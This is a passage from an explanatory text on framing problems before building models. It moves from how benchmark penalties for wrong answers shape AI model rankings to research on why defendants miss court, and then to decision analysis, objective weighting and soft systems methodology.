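The penalty for wrong answers can decide which model looks best. Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and scored 54 on the test, while Opus 5.5 scored 48. The scores of both Gemini models fit a rule that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, it must have answered about 65 per cent correctly and 17 per cent wrongly. It would then beat Carbon under any penalty below about 0.6, including right-or-wrong grading, where the penalty is zero.

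A test may measure guessing but give it little weight. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on the questions used to measure guessing makes up 10 per cent of the firm's overall index, and not guessing makes up 5 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate was 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, which would have lowered its index score by less than half a point. Its overall score still rose by 5 points.

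These rates measure how often a model guesses, but they do not by themselves establish that grading causes the guessing. Raters who favour bluffing, or a model's poor sense of its own confidence, could also explain it. Right-or-wrong tests are common in the field, yet the three companies' rates range from 4 to 59 per cent, so the tests cannot be the only cause, although developers may differ in how hard they try to raise their test scores. A better test of the diagnosis would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses points for wrong answers, and compare how often each guesses.

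## Methods for finding causes before building a model

The experiment with two copies of a model would test a diagnosis only after someone had built the system, but an organization can often test a suspected cause earlier and more cheaply. The methods range from a ten-minute conversation to a trial with thousands of people, and they differ in what they can establish. Missed court dates are a good case for comparing them, because researchers have asked people why they missed court and tested remedies in randomized trials, while courts have mostly tried to predict who will not appear.

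### Who will miss court, and why

American state courts handle about 66 million cases a year, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025). Most people attend their hearings, but defendants who miss one may face an arrest warrant, a fine or jail.

Courts often treat missed court dates as a prediction problem. Dane County, Wisconsin, uses the Public Safety Assessment, which scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, based on nine facts about them. According to *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a research review for the county, officials may consult the score when they set release conditions, and they use cash bail partly to deter absences.

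The label "failure to appear" covers both a defendant who fled the state and one whose bus was late. Currin cites the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin, who thinks that people at real risk of fleeing are a very small part of the total. A model can predict the combined label well without anyone learning which kind of absence it predicts. The difference matters because the threat of losing bail money might stop someone planning to flee but cannot help someone who forgot the date.

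Asking why people miss court leads to a different project. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (2025) reports a national poll that asked for the main reason the respondent or a household member had missed a hearing. The most common reason was forgetting (37 per cent), followed by work or other obligations (18 per cent). Receiving no notice, having no ride and being afraid of going to jail were each named by 8 per cent, and confusing information by 5 per cent. The poll covered traffic and family cases as well as criminal ones.

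Hickman, Yang and colleagues surveyed people in Kentucky and Utah whom police had arrested on a warrant for missing court (*What Really Prevents Court Appearance?*, 2025). Currin reports that the 432 respondents most often said they had forgotten the date or had not known about it. Deliberate avoidance was among the least common reasons, though people facing serious charges mentioned it more often. The survey probably understates deliberate avoidance, because it could not include anyone who had fled and not been caught, and because people in trouble with a court have reason not to admit that they stayed away on purpose.

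### Asking why five times

The five whys method comes from Toyota's factories. A team writes down the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why about each answer until it reaches something it can fix. Five is only a rule of thumb. *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2022) recommends the method for a "very superficial" review and warns against relying on it to investigate incidents in complex systems.

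Suppose a team asks why a New Yorker missed a hearing about an open container of alcohol. She forgot the date because her only notice was a form she had received two or three months earlier. She had hardly noticed the date on it because it was near the bottom, below details about the police officer. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) describes such a form, which gave more space to the offence than to the hearing. If the team asks why once more, it may conclude that the form's designer was thinking of the police rather than the person who had to come to court, and that the remedy is a new form.

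Another team might start from the fact that she was at work that morning. Her employer does not give time off for court, and the court sits only during working hours because that is when its staff work. This team would recommend evening hearings. Both teams' accounts could be true at once.

Card (2016) makes this objection in *The problem with '5 whys'*, using a hospital case in which a patient received someone else's medicine. One series of whys starts with a missing wristband, leads to a jammed label printer and ends at poor product design. Another starts with two patients who had similar names and shared a room, and ends at a culture of "just get the job done". A fuller diagram had 30 causal paths and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so one root cause was at most about 3 per cent of what the hospital could have worked on.

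Card also objects to the assumption that the last why is the best place to act. A barcode reader that blocks a dose until a nurse scans the wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer, even though it addresses a cause much closer to the accident.

His other example, a favourite of trainers, is the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. Midges swarmed to its floodlights, and cleaning off their remains was damaging the stone. A consultant recommended turning on the lights an hour later, which cut the midges by about 85 per cent. But tourists who had travelled a long way to take photographs complained, and the lights went back to the earlier time. The diagnosis was correct, but nobody had asked what else people wanted from the monument.

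Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, extend the criticism to hospital investigations in general. They think the name itself encourages people to look for a single cause and tell a simple, linear story. Investigators work to deadlines among colleagues they will see again, may stop when they reach a cause that suits everyone, and tend to choose weak remedies. In one hospital, a surgical team implanted the wrong lens in a patient's eye after two lenses had ended up in the operating room. The hospital responded with a protocol, training, better documentation and a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

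Peerally and colleagues give reminders as an example of a weak remedy, but reminders are also the best-known remedy for missed court dates. Unlike a poster urging surgeons to do what they already know they should, a text message may tell a defendant something she has forgotten. This reasoning doesn't prove that texts would work, though.

### Fishbones and causal diagrams

Card recommends methods that consider several causes, including the fishbone diagram. A team writes the problem at the head of the fish and draws a spine with a rib for each kind of cause, such as people, procedures, equipment and surroundings. It then writes suspected causes along each rib. The ribs remind people to consider causes outside their own department.

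Interviews are a good way to identify possible causes. In *Understanding and Reframing an Individual’s Failure to Appear in Court*, the Safety and Justice Challenge, a programme that aims to reduce jail populations, describes interviews with 50 people, most of them in jail on a warrant for missing court. According to Currin, 68 per cent of them mentioned responsibilities such as work, illness or caring for a family. More than 54 per cent had a practical difficulty such as transport, and 28 per cent described fear, confusion or bad experiences with the court. One homeless man had to stay at a library until 2.30 p.m. or risk losing his bed at the shelter that night. A court could work around the shelter's rule by holding his hearing later in the day.

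A fishbone diagram makes it harder to settle on one explanation too early. But it gives a guess as much space as a well-established cause, and it doesn't show how causes combine. For example, the homeless man's phone was also unreliable, so texting him might have failed unless his hearing was also moved, and vice versa.

A causal diagram is more demanding. The team draws an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects, with a separate diagram for each rival explanation. It then looks for data that should differ depending on which diagram is correct. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim because it means one factor has no direct effect on another.

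Currin describes a San Francisco study in which people with unstable housing were nearly 1.5 times as likely to miss a hearing as others. Perhaps they missed court because the court could not reach them:

$$\text{housing}\rightarrow\text{notice received}\rightarrow\text{attendance}$$

Or housing may also affect attendance directly, for instance because people have nowhere safe to leave their belongings. If $H$ is housing, $R$ is whether the person received a notice and $A$ is attendance, the first diagram implies

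$$A\perp H\mid R$$

The first diagram implies that, among people who received the notice, those with and without stable housing should attend equally often. If they do not, the diagram is wrong, and better contact details alone will not close the gap. The test assumes that nothing else affects both who receives a notice and who attends. A court could run this test on its existing records if it recorded which notices arrived.

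A diagram can also show that a comparison is misleading. When New York began sending text reminders, only people who had given the police a phone number could get them. About 29.9 per cent of those who got texts missed court, compared with 40.8 per cent of people who had given no number, a difference of 10.9 percentage points. But more reliable people may be more willing to give their number. The diagram would then have arrows from reliability to both "gave a number" and "attended". Fishbane and colleagues could check this because they had randomly withheld texts from some people who had given a number. Of those people, 37.9 per cent missed court. The texts therefore accounted for 8 of the 10.9 points, and the other 2.9 came from differences between people who gave a number and people who didn't.

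A similar problem arose in California, where an office asked clients to reply "yes" to a reminder. Judges issued warrants for missing the next hearing against 2.9 per cent of those who replied and 16.8 per cent of those who did not. Replying may strengthen people's resolve to attend, or the people who reply may be those who were coming anyway. Both explanations fit the figures, so no analysis of the replies can distinguish them. The office would have to ask only a random half of its clients to reply, then compare the two halves.

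### Testing a suspected cause

If a team thinks people miss court because they forget, it can remind a random half of those with court dates and compare the two groups' attendance. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so a clear difference shows that the reminder had an effect.

A trial in which text reminders improve court attendance does not quite show that people had missed court because they forgot. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them. A text that mentions an arrest warrant might bring people to court by frightening them, even if they remembered the date. A trial is more informative about causes when the remedy acts on one suspected cause and little else.

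Fishbane and colleagues tested two remedies in New York, where about 40 per cent of people summoned for minor offences missed their court date. The first was a redesigned summons with the date and place at the top and a warning about warrants in bold on the front. Because the city did not assign the forms at random, the researchers compared the last people to get the old form from each police officer with the first to get the new one from that officer. The new form reduced absences by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 per cent.

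The second remedy was a series of text messages sent seven days, three days and one day before the hearing, and this trial was randomized. Messages that mentioned the consequences of missing the hearing reduced absence by 8.9 points, messages that helped people plan their trip reduced it by 6 points, and a mixture of both reduced it by 9.9 points.

Fishbane and colleagues conclude that many people had not known the date or the penalty. In an online experiment, 38 per cent of participants shown the new form could recall the court date shortly afterwards, compared with 19 per cent of those shown the old one. When New York stopped issuing warrants over many minor offences in 2017, absences for those offences did not rise significantly, which suggests that few people had been weighing the penalty. But messages about consequences were more successful, possibly because they changed the minds of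 some people who had decided to stay away.

The texts had a larger effect on each person than the form, which reached everybody. But only about 11 per cent of defendants gave a phone number, so an 8-point improvement among them lowered the city's overall rate by about 0.9 points.

*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, including people facing serious charges. Reminders lowered the share who received a warrant at their next court date from 12.1 to 9.7 per cent, and the share who went to jail over a missed date from 6.6 to 5.2 per cent. The messages cost about 60 cents per person per case.

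In their manuscript, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues wrote that the result supports the theory that lapses of memory or comprehension, rather than deliberate disobedience, "drive" missed appearances. The abstract of the published version says that such lapses "contribute" to them. "Contribute" is the right word, because about four in five of the warrants remained.

Half of the people in the poll who had missed a hearing gave a main reason that The Pew Charitable Trusts think a reminder could address. The trials in New York and Santa Clara reduced absences or warrants by only about a fifth, which is less than the poll would suggest. The people and cases differed, and some texts surely went unread. Forgetting is also easy to admit to. But 79 per cent of the people in Hickman and colleagues' survey gave two or more reasons for missing court, and a reminder does not help much if the person also has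 no way to get there.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier trials of text reminders, three of which found no statistically significant effect. In the smallest, with 946 defendants, warrants were slightly more common among people who got texts. Owens and Sloan (2022), in *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?*, found that texts made defendants with housing in Shasta County, California, about 10 per cent less likely to miss court, although the estimate is uncertain. They found no difference for homeless defendants, but their abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, a catalogue of economic trials, says they could not rule out large effects in either direction.

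The trial of transport was even weaker. Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, gave transit cards to people leaving jail in Seattle on randomly chosen days. The first cards held $15, which half of the recipients had spent within 22 days. The average hearing was 27 days away, so many had no free travel left when they needed it. The researchers switched to cards that gave free travel for two to three months. Then COVID-19 disrupted the courts and ended the trial with 468 people instead of the planned 4,000.

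| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New summons form, New York | Missed court date | 47% | 41% |
| Texts, New York | Missed court date | 38% | 30% |
| Texts, Santa Clara County | Warrant at next court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Texts, Shasta County, people with housing | Missed court date | 50% | 44% |
| Transit cards, Seattle | Missed first pretrial hearing | 42% | 47% |

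Brough and colleagues conclude that transport subsidies alone do not have large benefits. One can work out what "large" means here. The estimated effect had a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. By the usual standards, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about

$$(1.96+0.84)\times 4.7\approx 13\text{ points}$$

The texts in New York would have failed that test. With 4,000 people, the standard error would have been about two thirds smaller, and the trial could have detected an effect of roughly 4 points. The actual evidence is compatible with free travel preventing a moderate number of absences. It also covers only bus fares, not transport in general, because a free card doesn't help people who live where no bus runs.

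Even after a trial shows that a remedy works, the remedy still has to reach people. In a review that The Pew Charitable Trusts cite, reminders of various kinds improved court attendance in 11 of 12 studies. But in states where people must sign up for them, between 2 and 30 per cent of eligible cases were enrolled. Arizona, which enrols people automatically, reached 90 per cent. A court with low enrolment might therefore gain more from changing the sign-up rule than from a model that predicts who most needs a text.

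### Maps drawn by the people affected

A trial tests a cause that somebody has already thought of, and the people who formulate a problem may never have faced it themselves. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the people a system will affect should help draw the causal map. It also proposes that the map include feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause. The causal diagrams described above usually leave these out.

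Participants begin with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow has a plus sign if more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign if it leads to less. In one possible diagram of missed court hearings, more missed hearings lead to more warrants (+), more warrants to more time in jail (+), more time in jail to less stable work and housing (−), and more stable work and housing to fewer missed hearings (−). A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so here a rise in missed hearings leads to a further rise. A loop with an odd number is balancing. For example, if more missed hearings lead a court to send more reminders (+), and more reminders lead to fewer missed hearings (−), the loop counteracts the rise.

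The next step is a stock and flow diagram. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like water in a bath, and flows are what fill and drain it. In Martin and colleagues' lending example, the number of borrowers is a stock. New loans add to it, and people leave it by repaying or defaulting. Clouds at the ends of the flows mark the edge of the model. The flow of people who default ends in a cloud, so the diagram leaves out any further effect of default on the system. A participant who has defaulted on a loan might well object to that omission.

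For the courts, let $W$ be the number of people with open warrants. Each month $N$ new defendants have a hearing and a share $a$ of them miss it. A share $c$ of the people with warrants come back to court, voluntarily or under arrest, and a share $b$ of those miss their next hearing and get a new warrant. Then

$$W_{t+1}=W_t+aN-c(1-b)W_t,\qquad W^*=\frac{aN}{c(1-b)}$$

where $W^*$ is the level at which the stock stops changing. Suppose there are 1,000 new defendants a month, 20 per cent of them miss court, 10 per cent of people with warrants come back each month, and half of those miss the next hearing. The number of open warrants settles at 4,000. If reminders cut both rates of absence by a fifth, to 16 and 40 per cent, it settles at about 2,667. Absence rates have fallen by a fifth and open warrants by a third, because fewer people go round the loop again. The figures are invented, but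 a court could replace them with its own and try out remedies on paper.

Martin and colleagues want participants to learn the notation well enough to build and criticize models on their own, and to help decide which interventions come first. In an ordinary consultation, participants would only supply information.

A map like this could lead a court to use a model to predict which defendants its messages will fail to reach, rather than who will miss court. The court would also have reason to distrust past absences as a sign of character, since jail and lost housing after an earlier absence may have helped cause the later ones, which is another case of decision dependency.

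Martin and colleagues propose the method but do not test it on a machine learning project. They cite uses in public health, ecology and social work, including mental health care in Afghanistan, but these uses do not show that the method leads to better target variables. They think the developers of the health-cost algorithm would probably have avoided their mistake if Black patients had taken part on equal terms. That may be true, but the patients would have needed to know that the developers meant to use spending as a proxy.

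Recruiting participants is also difficult. Researchers for the Safety and Justice Challenge study first contacted 76 people from a list, offering $50 each, and got one interview. Flyers at two community centres produced three more. Currin recounts that they found the other 46 only after investigators from the public defender's office agreed to interview people in jail. Building a model takes far more than one conversation, and people who miss court because they work nights or have no transport are likely to miss the workshops for the same reasons, so the map would be made by people with fewer obstacles.

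Those who do come may have little power. If residents conclude that the court schedules too many hearings, but the court has already decided to buy a prediction system, their map will change nothing, though the court can still say that it consulted them. A fair check on such a project is whether the participants could have stopped it or changed its target. Even when they have that power, the map needs testing, because people do not always know why something happened to them. For example, a woman who forgot her hearing may never suspect that the layout of the form contributed.

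### Choosing "the" cause

Testing can show that several things contributed to an absence, but not which of them deserves to be called *the* cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré point out that a fire needs both oxygen and a dropped cigarette, yet people call the cigarette the cause. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a process for safety, they would blame the oxygen. Both factors are necessary in each case, and people pick the one that is abnormal in that setting. The choice also depends on who is asking. Hart and Honoré suggest that a farmer may call drought the cause of a famine, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to build up reserves.

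Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that moral rules have a similar influence. They discuss an experiment in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative staff may take, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. People tend to say the professor caused the problem, although each took one pen. Hitchcock and Knobe think this tendency is useful because it directs attention to things people could sensibly change.

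Assumptions about causes can direct attention badly. Fishbane and colleagues asked people to judge missed court dates and other lapses, such as failing to pay a bill or see a doctor. Participants thought missing court was more likely to be deliberate. Only 43 per cent preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to a heavier penalty for missing court, compared with an average of 65 per cent for the other lapses. In another experiment, asking people to write down one way to miss court by accident raised support for such help from 63 to 82 per cent, although it gave them no new evidence about how often such accidents happen.

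Norms also affect whose absence people treat as the problem. In *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court*, Graef, Mayson and colleagues (2024) examined ten years of cases in Philadelphia. Defendants missed at least one hearing in 19 per cent of cases, while an essential witness or a private lawyer missed at least one in 53 per cent. Police officers, victims and private lawyers each missed hearings at a higher rate than defendants. Even a perfect model of defendants' absences would therefore leave out most of the people who fail to appear, which limits its use to a court that wants fewer stalled cases.

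Causes are still a matter of fact. An experiment can show whether text messages bring more people to court, and the answer is the same for a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. But a single absence can have several root causes. In *Identifying and Addressing the Real Barriers to Appearing in Court*, ideas42 points out that defendants wait for hours at hearings where the lawyers report on progress and the judge sets another date, and that courts do not need them at most of these hearings. If a defendant forgets a hearing where she isn't needed, either a reminder or a rule excusing her from attending would have prevented the absence. A court that regards its timetable as fixed will attribute the absence to her forgetting.

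## How decision analysis structures objectives

A court that keeps its timetable however many people miss hearings has in effect put the timetable ahead of attendance, perhaps without ever discussing what the timetable is for. Decision analysis, which Raiffa helped to found, offers methods for having that discussion. An analyst helps people write down what they want from a decision, what they could do and what each option would lead to, and then compares the options. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who wrote a well-known book with Raiffa, thinks that most people do this in the wrong order, coming up with an option or two before they ask what they want.

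### From a wish list to objectives

Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* starts with values, meaning anything people care about in a particular decision. Suppose a job centre can pay for one of two programmes for unemployed people. Its manager begins with a wish list of everything the choice might achieve. People often run out of ideas in less than fifteen minutes, and Keeney tells them to double the list. Prompts help. For example, the manager might imagine a programme that places people in night-shift warehouse jobs, ask what would be bad about it, and realize that clients with small children need daytime hours. Keeney also suggests looking for values in an organization's goals, its constraints and the slogans in its mission statement.

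The manager then rewrites each item as an objective with a verb and an object, such as "shorten time out of work", and asks why it matters. Getting clients to attend more interviews matters only because interviews lead to jobs, so it is a means objective. She keeps asking until she reaches the fundamental objectives. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to good construction, which is a means to fewer accidents, which is a means to saving lives. These questions lead to purposes, not to causes as the five whys do.

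People can classify the same objective differently. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney point out that learning is a means for a student who only wants a higher salary, but fundamental for one who enjoys knowing things. The job centre's manager could also keep asking why work matters, since it is partly a means to income and health. Suppose she stops at the objectives this decision can affect, which are that clients get work soon and still have it later.

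### Choosing measures

Each objective needs a measure before anyone can compare options on it. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy measures. A natural measure is in general use and means the same to everyone, such as days, dollars or deaths. A constructed measure is a scale built for the purpose, such as a score from 0 to 4 for how well a job suits a client, with a written description of each level. Air pollution standards often rely on proxy measures. Keeney notes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the people who develop these standards have usually looked at parts per million of various pollutants, while the public also cares about health, visibility and jobs.

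Keeney and Gregory give five properties of a good measure. It should be unambiguous, so that everyone knows what a given level means. "In work after a year" is ambiguous until the job centre has said whether four hours a week counts. It should be comprehensive, covering the whole range of possible results and including only reasonable value judgements. "In work after a year" treats a client who lost a job after eleven months the same as one who never worked, which the centre may not want. It should be direct, describing the result people care about, and operational, so that the centre can get the information and use it to weigh one objective against another. Finally, it should be understandable to the people who rely on it.

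The direct measure is often less practical. A job centre can easily record how many days a client took to find work, but it must trace people who no longer visit to learn who still has a job a year later. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed faced similar conflicts, but also wanted a target that a model could predict well. Keeney and Gregory's list has no direct counterpart to that criterion, and a result can matter a great deal even if nobody can forecast it.

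### Weighing speed against lasting work

Programme A places people in work after 30 days on average, and 40 per cent of them still have work after a year. Programme B takes 60 days, and 65 per cent still have work. Assume that both programmes take similar clients and cost the same. Decision analysts commonly combine such results in an additive value function:

$$V(x)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

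Here $x_i$ is an option's result on objective $i$, $v_i$ turns that result into a score from 0 for the worst result on offer to 1 for the best, and $w_i$ is the objective's weight. A scores 1 on speed and 0 on retention, while B scores 0 and 1. If $w$ is the weight on speed, then

$$V(A)=w,\qquad V(B)=1-w$$

and A wins only if speed has more than half the weight.

The weight $w$ depends on how much speed and retention could change, so the manager can't find it by asking which matters more in general. In swing weighting, she imagines a programme with the worst result on both measures, 60 days and 40 per cent, and decides whether she would rather cut the wait to 30 days or raise retention to 65 per cent. She gives the change she prefers 100 points and rates the other against it. If retention gets 100 and speed gets 60, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and B wins.

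For every hundred clients, A gives 3,000 more days of early work than B, but B leaves 25 more clients in work after a year. A is therefore better only if 120 days of early work, spread across the clients, are worth more than one extra client in work at the end of the year.

If the centre never recorded who kept their jobs, an analyst may leave retention out and compare the programmes on speed alone. This sets retention's weight to zero, so A wins by 1 to 0 even if everyone at the centre thinks lasting work matters more than speed. A model trained to recommend whichever programme gets a client into work soonest also gives retention zero weight in its objective function.

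Even a rough estimate of retention would be better. With the manager's weights, B scores higher than A if its retention rate is more than 15 percentage points above A's. The centre could telephone 200 former clients of each programme. If they all answered and the rates were 40 per cent for A and 65 per cent for B, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 15.5 to 34.5 points. The lower end is just above 15, so the result would favour B.

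The weights are valid only for the ranges the manager had in mind. Suppose someone adds programme C, which takes 60 days and leaves only 15 per cent of clients in work. Nobody would choose C, because B is just as fast and has far better retention. But the retention scale now runs from 15 to 65 per cent, so A's score on it rises from 0 to 0.5. With the old weights, A's total becomes 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.69, which puts it ahead of B's 0.625 although neither programme has changed. If the manager compares the changes again, retention should get more weight because its range has doubled, and B wins as before. Rescaling every column of a dataset from 0 to 1 and then applying fixed weights can cause the same error.

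Counting means objectives alongside fundamental ones, which Keeney calls double counting, also distorts the result. Suppose the manager adds "more interviews in the first month", on which A does better, gives it 30 per cent of the weight and shrinks the other weights in proportion. A now wins by 0.56 to 0.44, although interviews matter only because they lead to jobs.

Adding up scores assumes that the value of an improvement on one objective does not depend on the others. That may be false here, since getting a job a month sooner does little for someone who loses it a week later. If so, the sum overstates A's value.

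Expressing weights in money can also make them less abstract. Keeney asks whether it is worth $30 million to cut an offshore platform's annual chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the platform lasts 30 years, the reduction would prevent about 0.03 failures on average, so a company that answers yes values avoiding a failure at $1 billion or more.

### Giving proxies too much weight

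Weighing a proxy is harder, because people must also judge how much a change in the proxy would affect the underlying objective. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) tested whether people can do this. Each participant judged the outcomes of pollution controls twice, once by cost and pollution-related illness, and once by cost and emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes. In a simulated policy decision, this bias led to substantially worse choices.

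Suppose halving emissions would prevent only 100 of a city's 1,000 illnesses, because most of them have other causes. An official who would pay $1,000 to prevent one illness should pay at most $100,000 for the cut. But an official who relies only on a feeling that health matters more than money may give the emissions scale the weight that preventing all 1,000 illnesses deserves. Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations of the bias. In the one that fitted best, people relied on a general sense of which objectives are important instead of working out how much of one they would exchange for another.

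Swing weighting should help because its questions are about specific amounts, but it doesn't show the official how emissions affect illness. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a way to deal with this when a decision-maker starts with a ready-made list of measures, as a data scientist with a database usually does. The decision-maker works out which objectives lie behind the measures, uses the measures to predict how each option would perform on each objective, and then weighs the objectives. In the pollution example, the official would first predict illness from emissions and then decide how much preventing illness is worth.

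### Objectives people forget

These methods help only with objectives someone has thought of. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28 and marked those that matched ones they had already written. Among the 62 students who completed the exercise correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them beforehand. About seven in ten had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

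More time did not solve the problem. Another 28 students, who were looking for summer internships, had a week to list their objectives and got a reminder halfway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had thought of 7.4.

These figures may exaggerate how much people forget, because it is easy to tick a sensible-looking item. As a check, Bond and colleagues also asked the internship students to rate mentoring other employees, an objective none of them had mentioned, and it got only 2.9. This suggests the students did not rate everything highly, but it doesn't show that the forgotten objectives would have changed anyone's choice. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

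Experienced managers also left out many objectives. In 1995 Keeney began working with Seagate, a maker of disk drives that was combining about a dozen firms into a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. On average, each named only 14 of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list, which the group agreed represented what the company wanted. A data science team that asks one manager what a project is for may get a similarly incomplete answer.

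Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives. They had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship, then randomly assigned each student one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests included a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important to them.

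| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.6 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.8 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.1 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.9 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.9 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.6 |

The students had started with 6.4 objectives on average. The warning made the biggest difference, and a high target added more. Some students who had to find nine may have split one objective into several, but on average they rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones.

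Seeing examples did not help people list their objectives. In an experiment with 158 students, those who saw four sample objectives at the start later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 among those who saw none. Bond and colleagues think the samples kept people's minds on similar ideas. For the same reason, they advise group members to write their own lists before talking to each other. If someone opens a planning meeting by suggesting accuracy and cost as objectives, the others may propose few different ones.

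### Whether values can come first

Keeney's principle is "values first". Bond and colleagues support it with a 1999 study by Leon, in which people who started from values got a more inclusive picture of the decision than people who started from options. But Keeney also accepts that going back and forth between values and options is useful, and one of his prompts is to imagine an option and ask what is wrong with it. Bond and colleagues also recommend trial periods, such as renting a home before buying it, because people discover what they care about by living with a choice.

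People also have to define the decision before they can list their values. In slides for Telfer School of Management's *Improving Your Decision-Making*, Keeney puts "State the decision" ahead of "Identify your values". If the job centre's decision is which programme to pay for, its manager will list what she wants from a programme. If she asks instead why local people are out of work, she may learn that the largest employer nearby requires a driving licence, which she could not have learned by adjusting the weights for speed and retention. This supports putting diagnosis first, although her values affect which explanations she looks for, just as values affect what people name as the cause of a missed hearing.

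Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber doubted that any fixed order of steps could work for problems of public policy. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as those in chess, where the task is clear and a player can tell when it is solved. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information needed to understand it depends on people's ideas for solving it. In their example of poverty, someone who suspects a weak economy will collect different facts and consider different remedies from someone who suspects a lack of skills. A planner could know in advance everything worth asking only by first thinking of every possible solution.

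Rittel and Webber added that wicked problems have no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a city that builds a motorway can't easily undo it.

If Rittel and Webber are right, a list of objectives is never certain to be complete, and an objective function written at the start of a project may omit something that people would think of only after seeing a proposed solution, such as the borrowers just below CarCorp's cut-off. An incomplete list is still worth writing down at the start, as long as it can be revised. The job centre can find out how many of B's clients keep their jobs without settling what unemployment is, and it can add to its list when a new option shows that something is missing.

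### Soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland, a systems researcher at Lancaster University, came to similar conclusions after systems engineering failed in messy management situations. Systems engineering compares ways of achieving objectives that are taken as given. *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland's summary of thirty years' work, describes how he and others gradually replaced that approach with soft systems methodology, in which people work out what they want as they study the situation.

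Checkland and Poulter (2010), in a chapter also called *Soft Systems Methodology*, describe a cycle of four activities that usually overlap. They prefer "problematical situation" to "problem" because "problem" implies a solution that would get rid of it permanently.

The cycle starts with finding out about the situation, often by drawing a "rich picture" of the people involved, their views and their relationships. In one example, a new headteacher whose school has overspent must decide who should provide its meals. Parents want healthier food at no extra cost, and pupils want burgers and chips. An employee of the current caterer is leaving to start a business and wants the contract. The chairman of the governors, who runs a catering company, thinks the school could make a profit from meals. When all of this is on one sheet of paper, the people involved can point out what is wrong or missing.

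Next, the group builds several models of what people might be trying to do, each from a single point of view. Each model starts from a "root definition" of the form "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". A finance official might define a job centre as a system to get people off benefits, by matching them with the first suitable vacancy, in order to save public money. A client might define it as a system to get people into lasting work, by finding out what they can do and training them, in order to give them a secure income.

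The mnemonic CATWOE helps the group fill in each definition. It stands for customers, who benefit or suffer; actors, who do the work; the transformation, or what changes; the worldview that makes the change seem worthwhile; owners, who could stop it; and the environment, meaning constraints such as laws and budgets. The group then lists the activities the system would need, ideally between five and nine, and draws arrows to show which depend on which.

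The group also decides how it would judge success. Efficacy is whether the system produces the intended result, efficiency is whether it does so with the fewest resources, and effectiveness is whether the result serves a longer-term aim. In Checkland and Poulter's example, a pill that cures a headache is efficacious, but taking it may be ineffective if the headache was a sign of serious illness. Similarly, Programme A could get people hired but be ineffective if they are soon out of work again.

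People use the models to think of questions about the real organization, not to describe it or to plan an ideal one. In the client's model, for instance, someone has to check who still has work after a year. If the group asks who does that at the job centre and learns that nobody does, it has found the missing measure before an analyst can leave it out.

Finally, the group looks for changes that are desirable and feasible for the people involved. Checkland and Poulter look for an "accommodation", a version of the situation that people with different views can live with, because they think consensus is rare on anything important. For example, during the British coal strikes of the 1970s, miners went down every pit each day to keep the water pumps running because neither side was willing to lose the mines.

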